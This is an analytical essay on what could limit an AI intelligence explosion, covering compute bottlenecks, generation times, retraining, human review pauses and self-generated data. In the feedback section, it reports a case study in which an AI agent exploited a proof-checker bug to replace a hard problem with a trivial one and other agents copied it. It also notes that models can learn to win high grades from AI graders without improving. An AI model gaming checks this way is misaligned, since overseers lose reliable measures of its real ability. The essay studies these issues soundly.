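Better researchers can also get more out of each experiment by choosing more promising ideas, designing better tests and stopping early when a test is going badly. Estimates from manufacturing mostly measure the effect of adding workers, so they give little evidence about workers who are smarter or think faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one.

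Some ways of improving AI, such as writing better programs around an existing model or using its output to produce training data, may need few large experiments. Davidson argues that a company needs only one of these routes to work, and would move its effort to whichever made the best use of abundant labour. Economists find higher values of σ over long periods, perhaps because businesses need time to reorganise around a new mix of inputs. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AIs could reorganise AI research in days or weeks. These arguments are plausible, but they assume that the routes that need few large experiments can improve AI by more than one or two orders of magnitude. Otherwise, the company will need large experiments again.

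He also questions whether the formula applies at all. Economists typically estimate σ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, but an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude.

Davidson's best guess is that ρ is between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1. He bases this mainly on which speeds seem believable. With equal weights, a σ of 0.83 means that an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could speed up AI software by only a factor of 32, and he thinks a cap much lower than that is hard to believe. If compute instead has a weight of two-thirds, the same cap requires a σ of about 0.89.

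He concludes that a shortage of compute probably wouldn't stop an explosion in its early stages but could well do so after a few orders of magnitude. His formula suggests that the shortage could matter sooner. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, 1% more labour always raises research output by 0.5%. If σ is 0.83, the increase also starts at 0.5% but falls to 0.2% by the time labour has grown 900-fold, which is roughly what full automation provides. With their other median values unchanged, *r* then falls from 1.2 to about 0.5, and each doubling of software takes 9% longer than the last instead of 3% less time. Even if research still began at eight times its old speed, software would double at most 16 times in the first year (two years' worth of progress), compared with about 35 times in the median case (more than four years' worth).

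Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements will increase effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year, without new hardware. He says this probability is much higher than one based on economic estimates alone.

### Experiments that could settle it

Estimates of the returns to research depend heavily on the size of the compute bottleneck. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if compute has a weight of two-thirds and σ is 1, holding compute constant cuts the returns by a factor of three, which brings all their central estimates below 1. Davidson and Houlden made a much smaller deduction for this bottleneck, from 4 to 3. If they had divided by three instead and kept their other adjustments, their median *r* would have been about 0.5.

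Ho and Whitfill call for experiments that give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each group improves its algorithms. They also want tests of how well methods that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. Testing this at the frontier would take as much compute as a frontier training run, so few organisations could do it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomise both labour and experiment compute across their teams, perhaps using AI labour instead of people to save money. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

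Nobody has published a randomised test of this kind at a leading company, but several studies have varied or measured the compute available to AI agents. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), an agent repeated eight research projects on much faster chips, and the average score that an automated reviewer gave its papers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents made most of their gains early and typically stopped improving after about nine hours, when they began to lose track of their work and repeat similar experiments.

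These agents had too few good ideas about what to test, so extra chips did little for them. This doesn't refute the sceptics, who expect compute to be the bottleneck, because compute would become the scarce input once agents had learned to use it well. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that runs which used more of their compute budget tended to score higher, even with the same agent and model, but that could also be because an agent keeps going when its search is going well. *RSIGym* (2026) provides a test environment that now lets researchers make a cleaner comparison, at least on a small scale, by changing only an agent's budget.

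Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested Davidson's claim about better experiments more directly in *TasteVal*. They gave AI models eight research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The models could only design experiments and interpret the results, and the same separate coding agent always wrote the code. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, to work under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt as the baseline.

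Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the best experts needed 2.3 times as much compute as the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). In the production function, this advantage has the same effect as multiplying experiment compute by 2.3, so a cap of 32 would rise to about 74. The leading models' advantage has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

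Extending this trend for years would be a mistake. It covers less than a year, and the quality of the final results, regardless of compute, has doubled only about every 15 months throughout. The problems also had quick feedback and results that were easy to check. Because each attempt ran one experiment at a time, the 2.3 figure measures time saved on one chip. A company with thousands of chips runs many experiments at once, and nobody knows whether better choices would save as much there.

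### Why the last tasks matter most

All this assumes that AI can do every part of the research. If people still have to do some of it, they could become the bottleneck before the chips do. Tadepalli (2026) models this case in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and points out a flaw in simpler models, which just add up labour. Those models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

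Tadepalli divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of AI progress. Capability (α) is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and people do the rest. Efficiency is how much work AI does on its tasks per unit of compute. The parameter σ measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another, and Tadepalli assumes it is below 1.

Even with unlimited AI labour, research capacity can't exceed *L*/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)), where *L* is the amount of human labour, α is the share of tasks AI does, and σ measures how easily work on one task can substitute for work on another. If AI does 90% of the tasks, human researchers can all move to the other 10%, and each of those tasks gets ten times as much labour as before. If σ is 0, extra work on the automated tasks can't make up for a shortage of work on the rest, so research can go at most ten times as fast. If σ is 0.5,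 the extra work partly makes up for the shortage. The exponent is then 2, and the cap rises to 10² = 100 times the human level.

The table gives research capacity as a multiple of what people could do without AI. Its last column applies Tadepalli's full formula to a company with 900 times as much AI labour as human labour.

| Tasks automated | Cap if σ is 0 | Cap if σ is 0.5 | Capacity if σ is 0.5, with 900 times as much AI labour |
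|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 92 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 841 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 901 |

With σ at 0.5, automating the first 90% of tasks raises the cap 100-fold, and automating the next 9% raises it another 100-fold. A company could therefore automate half of its research and gain only fourfold in capacity, then quickly get most of the benefit of full automation as AI learned the last few tasks. At 99%, the human bottleneck has nearly gone, and the amount of AI labour the company can run becomes the limit.

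A shortage of experiment compute reduces all these gains. If labour and compute have equal weights and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, research output grows with the square root of labour. A company with 90% of tasks automated would then produce about 10 times its earlier output, and one with full automation about 30 times.

Tadepalli's main result is that a self-sustaining explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own version of the returns parameter *r*, and both must be above 1.

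For efficiency, he divides the growth rate of AI efficiency by the growth rate of research staff and gets 1.07, which is barely enough, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, he uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to software, and estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work left to people. This gives 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

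When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their ranges 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of cases. He warns that the data are too poor to treat this figure as the probability of an explosion. He puts more weight on the finding that efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of cases, which makes it the more likely bottleneck. Better knowledge of how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, more than all the other inputs together.

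But the capability estimate looks too optimistic. At the recent pace, with growth in training compute included, the time horizon doubles almost three times a year, so by this estimate AI would be taking over more than 90% of the remaining human work every year. That is hard to reconcile with the modest productivity gains that technical workers report. METR's tasks are self-contained and have a clear measure of success, and the horizon requires only a 50% success rate. Research tasks that are hard to specify or check may stay with people much longer than their length suggests, in which case capability could be the bottleneck.

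Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute, which he acknowledges could be one of the biggest bottlenecks. The model also assumes AI never automates 100% of tasks, so it covers the approach to full automation but not what follows. An AI far better than any person at choosing research directions would count only as a more efficient worker on that task.

### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger asked 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations what might hold back automated AI research. Compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews and data in 5. Some researchers saw the compute shortage as an engineering problem that more investment would solve, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth.

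One researcher at a leading AI company called human time "one massive binding constraint", and expected the constraint to disappear once models could reliably judge their own answers. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and many of them expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought that AI could already produce plenty of ideas and that the hard part was telling good ones from bad. A PhD student said this might stay difficult because most ideas are mediocre, a few are extremely valuable, and even people with decades of experience struggle to tell which is which.

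The interviews show what informed people worry about, but not how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, found some of them through personal contacts, and had one person sort the answers into themes. They did the interviews in August and September 2025, before the rapid improvement in AI's ability to design experiments that Jaffe and Sherburn measured in *TasteVal*. That measurement covers only part of what the researchers meant by ideas, because people had already chosen the problems. Choosing which problems are worth solving is much harder to test, since it may take years to learn whether a choice was good, and this work could be among the last left to people.

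## The time each round of improvement takes

Even if a company had all the chips it needed and AI did all its research, it would still have to design, train and test each new system before that system could help with research. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. The shorter it is, the more often improvements can build on each other within a few years.

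### Infinite progress in four years

Suppose the speed of computers doubles every two years, and AIs running on those computers take over all the work of designing the next ones. After the first doubling the AIs think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year. The third takes six months and the fourth takes three. The times add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, by which point computers would have doubled in speed infinitely many times.

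Ord credits this example to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, but the model in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) is slower and has no separate rounds. Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years, and that the halving time drops to two years once AI doubles the size of the computer science community. He used two equations:

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

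Here *c* is the size of the community, counting people and AIs, and *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. *R* is yearly spending on AI researchers, measured so that *R* = 1 buys as much research capacity as the whole human community at the starting price. *A* is 0.173, which gives the four-year halving time when *c* is 1.

In this model, *c* goes to infinity after about 4.6 years if *R* is 1, 11 years if it is 0.1, and 21.5 years if it is 0.01. Spending a hundred times less therefore makes the explosion take less than five times as long. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations had stopped working, but he thought the community could grow at least 100-fold in the 11-year case.

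Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-founded MIRI, used the four-year version in an online discussion in 1996. The economist Robin Hanson (1996) objected in a mailing-list reply that computing power isn't the same as smartness. In the mailing-list post *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) explained that he had only meant to illustrate positive feedback, and that nothing justified assuming the same doubling time forever. He also thought the example was pessimistic in one respect, because it included faster thinking but not better thinking.

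In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) looked for the weakest feedback between computer speed and knowledge that would still make knowledge infinite. He assumed that computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed. Knowledge then grows exponentially if speed is proportional to knowledge, but becomes infinite by a fixed date if speed is proportional to the square of knowledge.

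*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) examines which growth equations reach infinity in finite time. Starting from *x* = 1, the equation d*x*/d*t* = *x*^((*n*+1)/*n*) reaches infinity at time *n*. An exponent of 2 gives infinity at time 1, and an exponent of 1.01 gives it at time 100. Any exponent above 1 gives infinity in finite time, although that time can be very long. But d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 + log *x*) grows faster than any exponential and never reaches infinity in finite time.

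### What unbounded growth requires

These equations assume that every improvement feeds back into research immediately. Ord asks what happens if each improvement has to wait until the end of a round.

Suppose the gain in each round is the square of the current level. If the level starts at 1, the continuous equation d*A*/d*t* = *A*² reaches infinity after one unit of time. With separate rounds that each take one unit, the level goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This is still extremely fast, but the level is finite after every round, and only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date.

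Ord's general result concerns two sequences. *T*ₙ is the time that round *n* takes, and Δ*A*ₙ is how much it adds to ability. Growth becomes infinite by a fixed date if and only if both of these are true:

- **The round times have a finite sum.** In symbols, Σ*T*ₙ < ∞. Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about completing infinitely many steps.
- **The gains add up without limit.** In symbols, ΣΔ*A*ₙ = ∞. This is the boundlessness condition.

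If the round times have no finite sum, a company completes only finitely many rounds by any date, and finitely many finite gains have a finite total. If the gains have a finite sum, even infinitely many rounds can't take ability past a fixed limit. If the round times have a finite sum but the gains don't, infinitely many rounds finish within that total time and raise ability past every level.

For capability to grow without limit in a finite time, the round times must add up to a finite total and the gains must add up to an infinite one. Easily meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. Round times can shrink towards zero and still fail the first condition. If they are 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total grows forever, though very slowly. If they are 1 year, then ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, the total is 2 years. Small gains can meet the second condition. Adding the same fixed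 amount every round is enough, and so is adding 1, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on.

Whether an intelligence explosion becomes infinite depends mostly on how quickly the rounds of improvement get shorter, and hardly at all on how much each round adds to ability. Measuring ability by its logarithm doesn't change this.

For the near-term limit, though, the number of rounds that fit into a few years matters much more than whether the round times add up to a finite total. If rounds take 1, ½, ⅓ years and so on, the total is infinite and growth never becomes infinite, but a company would still complete 82 rounds in five years. If each round doubled its effective compute, that would be about 25 OOMs, far more than the 6 to 16 that Davidson and Houlden think is available. If round *n* instead takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, the total is finite and growth can reach infinity, but only after about 100 years.

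Both conditions almost certainly fail in reality. Software has an effective limit, so the total gains from it are finite, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero.

### A floor under the round time

Suppose each round takes at least a month and doubles the effective compute that a company gets from its chips. At most 12 rounds then fit in a year, so effective compute grows by at most a factor of 4,096, or 3.6 OOMs. In general, the yearly gain in OOMs is the number of rounds per year times log₁₀ of the growth factor per round. The table gives the result for other assumptions.

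| Shortest round | Rounds a year | OOMs at 1.5-fold a round | OOMs at 2-fold | OOMs at 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 1 month | 12 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 12 |
| 2 weeks | 26 | 4.6 | 7.8 | 26 |
| 1 week | 52 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 52 |

The largest figures are impossible if software can improve by at most 16 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Greenblatt's guess of 6 OOMs in the first year would require a gain of about 32-fold per round if rounds take three months, or 3.2-fold if they take one month.

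The rows and columns also aren't independent, because a company that retrains its AI every three months has three times as long to collect improvements as one that retrains monthly. If researchers at both companies find enough improvements for a doubling every month, the first company gains 8-fold per round and the second gains 2-fold, but both gain 3.6 OOMs in the year. Shorter rounds help because the better AI starts work sooner and finds the next improvements faster, so they achieve very little if each new AI isn't much better at research than the last.

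A short doubling time doesn't necessarily mean short rounds. A round that takes two months and quadruples ability has the same doubling time as one that takes a month and doubles it. The doubling time can fall towards zero while the generation time, the length of each round, stays constant, if each round multiplies ability by more than the last. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. He warns that rising growth rates alone can't establish where progress is heading. If ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued forever, ability still wouldn't become infinite by any fixed date.

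### From human pace to machine pace to a plateau

A floor under the round time and a ceiling on ability would make an explosion go through different phases. Ord describes the sequence he finds plausible, assuming that each round improves ability by about the same proportion:

0. People do all the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
1. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter. The growth rate itself rises, so progress is faster than exponential.
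2. The rounds can't get any shorter. Ability grows exponentially again, at a much higher machine-paced rate.
3. Improvements run out and ability levels off.

Suppose, for illustration, that the first round takes three months, each later round takes 10% less time than the one before, and each round doubles effective compute. With no minimum round time, infinitely many rounds would fit into 30 months, and effective compute would become infinite. If no round can take less than one month, the company reaches that floor after 11 rounds and nearly 21 months. It then completes one round a month, for a total of 26 rounds and a gain of 7.8 OOMs after three years. If every round had kept taking three months, it would have completed 12 rounds and gained 3.6 OOMs.

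If the gain per round never shrank, the company in this example would need almost four years to gain 11 OOMs, the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range. The gain probably would shrink, so the third phase would begin sooner and the remaining OOMs would take longer.

If each round added a fixed amount instead of a fixed proportion, the second phase would be linear. The floor would not make progress slow by ordinary standards in either case. Ord points out that AI research going ten times faster would bring a decade of human-paced progress every year, even if the shape of the curve never changed.

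### What fills a round

A full round includes designing the next model, pretraining it, improving it through reinforcement learning, testing it and putting it to work on research. Companies publish little about how long each stage takes. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) put the gap between releases of leading models at one to two years, so the usual three months of training took up an eighth to a quarter of that time. The estimates date from March 2025, so they are a baseline for AI research with human staff, not a forecast of how long a round will take after full automation.

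If a round consists of six months of design and six months of other work, and AI speeds up only the design, by a factor of ten, the round still takes 6.6 months. The stages can overlap, since researchers can look for the next improvements while a model trains. But the improved model can't help them until it has trained enough to be useful.

Pretraining takes a fixed amount of computation, so with the same chips a company can shorten it by using better algorithms or by training a less capable model. Reinforcement learning and testing can take longer as AI gets more capable. If a task takes an AI a full day, finding out whether it did the task well takes at least a day, however many copies run in parallel.

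Some loops require no training. An AI can rewrite its prompts or its scaffold (the program that gives a model tools and feeds its output back to it) in seconds. At the other extreme, Ord thinks that designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, could take decades. If speed were all that mattered, the scaffold loop would matter more than all the others.

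Redesigning an AI's scaffold changes only a tiny part of what makes it good at research. Ord expects that an AI which repeatedly redesigned its own scaffold might make some improvements and then stop, because the model inside would still be the same. For example, if the first rewrite makes it 20% more productive, the next 10%, the next 5% and so on, all the rewrites together will make it less than 1.5 times as productive. This loop could complete an enormous number of rounds and still fail the boundlessness condition in Ord's theorem.

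A new model may be able to use tools and instructions that were useless to the old one, which could give the fast loops more to improve. Fast loops would then add to the progress from each slow round without replacing it. How much they add is uncertain, and the fastest forecasts depend on it. In the growth model from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, the most favourable returns to research produce ten years' worth of progress in less than three months. If training a model still takes three months, nearly all of that progress has to come from improvements that don't need a new model.

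### The effect of retraining

Retraining would slow an explosion but probably wouldn't stop it, according to Forethought. As research speeds up, a company can use some of its gains in training efficiency to shorten its training runs instead of improving its models, so that training keeps pace.

Suppose software has to double five times before research goes twice as fast. To make the whole round twice as fast, the company must also halve the training time, which takes a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. The slowdown is much larger in extreme scenarios. If research goes twice as fast after a single doubling of software, the company needs two doublings instead of one when it also has to retrain.

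But five is too low for the median case, because it is based on an *r* (the returns to software research) of about 2.5. With the median *r* of 1.2, research would need 20 doublings to go twice as fast, or 21 with retraining. In the median run, *r* falls below 1 before then, so research never reaches twice its starting speed.

Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their simulations by changing how much each doubling time differs from the last. They replace the usual exponent, *e* = *p*(1/*r* − 1), with *e*/(1 + |*e*|), which is always closer to zero. As a result, progress accelerates more gradually. It also slows down more gradually, because a company can go back to longer training runs when research gets slower.

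| AI progress within one year | Without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 56% | 57% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 17% | 19% |

These differences are too small to mean much. The method also assumes that training runs can be as short as needed. That is a reasonable simplification in the median case, where software progress speeds up by little more than a third after full automation, so a three-month training run would only have to shrink to a little over two months. The assumption matters much more in the fastest cases, where training might have to take days. Forethought acknowledges that retraining could cause a much longer delay if companies can't split training across enough chips at once.

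A second Forethought calculation is less reassuring. Its spreadsheet model starts when AI suddenly automates all research. At that point, training still takes 100 days, and software is already improving about ten times faster than before. Half of the company's compute goes to finding better algorithms and half to continually retraining the AI. The model sets no upper limit on software progress, so Forethought measures how long software takes to reach infinity.

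| Doublings of software before research goes twice as fast | Months without retraining | Months with retraining, starting from 100-day runs | Months with retraining, starting from 30-day runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if training initially takes 100 days, and about twice as long if it takes 30. The delay is larger than in the first calculation because the company has had no chance to shorten its training runs in advance. If AI takes over research gradually, training will probably get shorter along the way, making the 20% estimate more accurate. If full automation comes as a surprise, progress in the first few months could be much slower than in the growth model.

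The comparison between columns in this table is more informative than the months themselves, which aren't a forecast because no real company will get to infinity. A company that had already cut its training runs to a month would have an advantage of six to eleven months over one that hadn't, except in the most extreme row.

### Human checks

None of these calculations includes time for people to decide whether to go ahead with the next round. Davidson and Houlden explicitly assume that the company never pauses to understand what its AI has discovered, make sure development is safe, or assess legal risks.

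In 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, as it announced in August, and Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments. In September, OpenAI shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model.

A pause in training lengthens the round unless researchers can use the time to prepare the next stage. Shelving a release might not lengthen it at all, because the company could still use the model internally to help build the next one. The round gets longer only if the company also restricts its own use of the model, for instance because it doesn't trust the model with access to its research systems.

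A two-week check by people would be a small part of a round today but could be most of a future one. It would make a three-month round about 15% longer and a one-month round almost 50% longer, and it would triple the length of a one-week round. If every new model had to wait for this check, no company could complete more than 26 rounds a year, however fast its AI worked. At a doubling per round, progress would be limited to 7.8 orders of magnitude a year.

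Companies could respond by making each round bigger, so that they needed fewer checks. The checks would then slow progress less, and each would have to cover a larger jump in capability. Ord mentions a limit on how much capability may increase per month, which avoids this problem because it applies to the total gain and not to the number of rounds. This limit would be harder to enforce, because capability has no agreed unit. He also mentions compulsory pauses at particular levels of capability, which would interrupt the explosion at those levels but not slow it between them.

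### Delays and ceilings

A single two-week pause moves everything after it back by two weeks. A check in every round lowers the growth rate, so the time lost keeps adding up. Both make AI reach a given level later, but neither changes the effective limit of software, so with unlimited time AI could still get just as far.

The near-term limit is how far progress can get by a deadline, so a delay can lower it. The size of the reduction depends on how fast progress would have been just before the deadline. If a company's effective compute would still have been doubling every month at that point, each month of delay means one fewer doubling.

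The progress lost to a delay is much smaller late in an explosion. In the median run of Davidson and Houlden's model, a year-long pause at the start of a five-year window would lose only the fifth year's progress, about 1.5 doublings of software or 0.2 OOMs of effective compute. In a one-year window, the same pause would eliminate all 35.5 doublings the company could otherwise have made.

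## Data, real-world experiments and the limits of prediction

A round of improvement helps only if the company can find out whether the new AI is better than the old one. In chess or programming, a computer can often check this within minutes. In medicine, it can require following patients for years, and an AI can't work out the result of a clinical trial just by thinking longer. If AI runs short of this kind of outside information, the near-term limit could be well below what its software and chips would otherwise allow.

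### Learning from answers that a computer can check

Early language models learned mainly by imitating human-written text. Developers now add a great deal of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model tries a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. The program checks mathematics by comparing the answer with a known one or running a proof checker, and it checks code by running tests. Nobody has to write out the solutions, so the model can find methods that no person has shown it. Genewein and colleagues report that the stages after pretraining, which often use artificial tasks of this kind, have started to use as much compute as pretraining, or more.

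The method works best on problems that the model can already solve some of the time. Suppose it makes 64 attempts at each problem. If about half succeed, training has plenty of successes and failures to compare. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, there is a 94% chance that all 64 fail, leaving no success to reinforce. A company therefore needs a steady supply of checkable problems near the limit of the model's ability, and harder ones each time it improves. Longer tasks also provide less information per hour of work, because a pass or a fail gives at most one bit however long the attempt takes.

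Many valuable abilities can't be checked automatically. No program can determine whether a business strategy is wise or a scientific question is worth ten years of work. Developers can use another AI to grade the answers, but the model may then learn to get high grades without getting better at the task.

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found this bottleneck in every kind of self-improvement they covered. They rank sources of feedback by strength, from formal checkers down to a model's opinion of its own work. Researchers have demonstrated more improvement where feedback is stronger. For instance, training a model on its own output works in mathematics and programming, but less well where nobody can check the answers. Without outside feedback, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes replace right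 answers with wrong ones. In a study of literary translation with nine models, revising the drafts improved fluency, style and terminology much more than faithfulness to the original.

The survey is more useful as an overview of the field than as a measurement. About three-quarters of the papers came out in 2026, so other researchers have had little time to test them, and the leading AI companies publish only part of what they do. Almost all the papers study systems that improve against a fixed standard while people check the results, so there is very little evidence on AI that revises its own standard of what counts as better.

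People depend on feedback too. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, reviews research on human expertise to estimate how far AI could go. He cites a comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau, in which weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants get good at their jobs, while clinical psychologists, intelligence analysts and stockbrokers perform badly despite long experience. Forecasters do the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right, whereas intelligence analysts face a new situation each time and may never find out.

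An AI working as an analyst would have a large advantage because thousands of copies could pool what they learned. Pooling helps when feedback is rare or noisy, but not when there is no feedback.

Formal checkers can fail as well. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which a group of AI agents tried to prove harder and harder mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. When they got stuck, one found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Some agents copied the trick, while others objected and tried to warn the organisers. If training had rewarded whatever passed that checker, the next model would have got better at exploiting the bug rather than at mathematics.

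This gets harder to prevent above the human level, where people can no longer supply better answers for comparison. Genewein and colleagues say that designing a practical test of general ability in that range is an open problem, and they think this problem could seriously slow progress.

### What self-generated data can add

If people can't supply enough data, an AI could learn from text that it has written itself. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, originally set out to prove that this leads to decline and not to an intelligence explosion. He models training as a series of rounds. In round *t*, the next model learns from the mixture

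*P*′ₜ = αₜ*P* + (1 − αₜ)*Q*ₜ

where *P* is the distribution of real data, *Q*ₜ is the distribution of the current model's output, and αₜ is the share of real data. Zenil assumes that αₜ falls towards zero, since he takes a truly self-improving AI to be one that ends up relying almost entirely on its own output. He also assumes that each model learns from a limited number of examples and tries only to match the mixture.

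Under these assumptions, the models lose variety. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 contains a certain idea, and the next model trains on 1,000 sentences. There is a 37% chance that none of those sentences contains the idea. If the new model never produces the idea, no later model can learn it from that model's output.

The models also drift away from the truth. Each round adds a small random error to the average output. Without real data to correct them, these errors build up like the steps of a random walk. After 100 rounds the typical error is 10 times that of a single round, and after 10,000 rounds it is 100 times.

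However, Zenil's own equation for this drift implies that a small share of real data is enough to contain it. If the share stays at 10%, the typical error settles at about 2.3 times the error from one round. At 1%, it settles at about 7 times. The error grows without limit only if the share falls to zero.

Training on limited samples can also take a very long time to do serious damage. If each model only copies the frequencies in *N* random examples from the previous model, the chance that two of its outputs differ shrinks on average by a fraction 1/*N* per round. With a million examples a round, that chance takes about 700,000 rounds to halve, far more than any company could complete in a few years. Rare ideas disappear much sooner. Real training also adds other errors, and in experiments where models learned from their own unfiltered output, they stagnated and even got worse.

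Zenil also uses the data-processing inequality, the theorem in information theory that processing a signal can't increase the information it carries about its source. A model that learns only from an earlier model's output therefore can't contain more information about the world than the earlier model did.

This is true, but a system can become more capable without gaining information about the world. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, yet finding good moves takes a huge amount of computation. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules and became far better than any person by playing against itself. In the original version of the paper, Zenil made an exception for such cases, where the truth is "strictly encoded in a formal, executable environment", but said that nothing comparable exists for language, general reasoning or the physical world.

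He has since narrowed his claim. In the revised paper, he accepts that proof checkers, performance tests, formal games and experiments can all provide a real signal of improvement, even with no people involved. He still argues that generating text and training on it doesn't amount to self-improvement unless something outside the model can reject a bad change. He supports this with small experiments in which a system kept improving when it received independently verified observations. When it learned only from evidence it had generated, it became perfectly consistent with that evidence but no better at the task.

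Leading AI companies don't work in the closed way that the original theorem requires. They already have several ways to bring in outside information or to make better use of what they have:

- **Longer searches.** A company can let a model spend a lot of compute on a problem, keep the best answer, and train the next model to reach it directly. AlphaZero learned in this way. It adds no facts about the world, and it requires some means of recognising the best answer.
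- **Simulations.** More computers produce more simulated experience. DeepMind trained its Adaptive Agent on a very large set of automatically generated tasks. The resulting skills carry over to reality only if the simulation is accurate enough.
- **Tools.** A model can run code, search databases or operate laboratory equipment, and learn from what happens.
- **Users.** Millions of people bring new problems every day, and their reactions contain information that no model could have generated.

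AI companies might get less information from users just as an intelligence explosion began. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to use models capable of AI research only internally, and a fifth expected a public release. A company that kept its best model internal would still have its own staff as users and could release weaker models, but it would learn less about how its best model performed outside AI research.

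An AI is also not a fully independent check on another AI. Zenil tested existing language models on predicting sequences of digits and compared them with a set of simple rules. The models departed from those rules in partly similar ways, with a correlation of 0.47 between models from the same family and 0.29 between models from different families. He treats this result as exploratory, and predicting digits is very different from judging research. But if the pattern holds more widely, a second AI would miss some of the same errors as the first.

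### Whether AI can form new concepts

Genewein and colleagues discuss a more basic worry, which they call the abstraction barrier. Language models learn from text that already describes the world in human concepts, such as force, gene or inflation. AI may be very good at combining these concepts but unable to form new ones from raw observations. In that case, each AI might stay close to the human level, apart from its speed and memory.

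They think a modern model trained on just as much text, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton, would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics.

The example combines two obstacles. Newton also began with only pre-Newtonian science, so a model that couldn't get as far as his laws would lack an ability that at least one person had. Better AI could overcome that obstacle. The other obstacle is missing data. Physicists developed quantum mechanics to explain measurements of light and atoms that nobody had made in Newton's time. Without those measurements, even a perfect reasoner would have had no good grounds for choosing it over countless other theories.

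### The pace of physical experiments

To judge how much this matters, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggests in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) estimating the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much more a project achieves if it gets more intelligence and everything else stays the same. Economists ask the same question about labour and capital. An air force with no spare planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots.

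Amodei thinks several things can keep greater intelligence from helping much. Cells and animals grow at a fixed speed, which limits how fast many experiments on them can run. Some fields lack data. Particle physicists have many clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them, so superintelligent physicists might do little better until someone built a larger accelerator. Some systems are too chaotic to predict, the laws of physics rule some things out, and people impose other limits, such as the rules for clinical trials.

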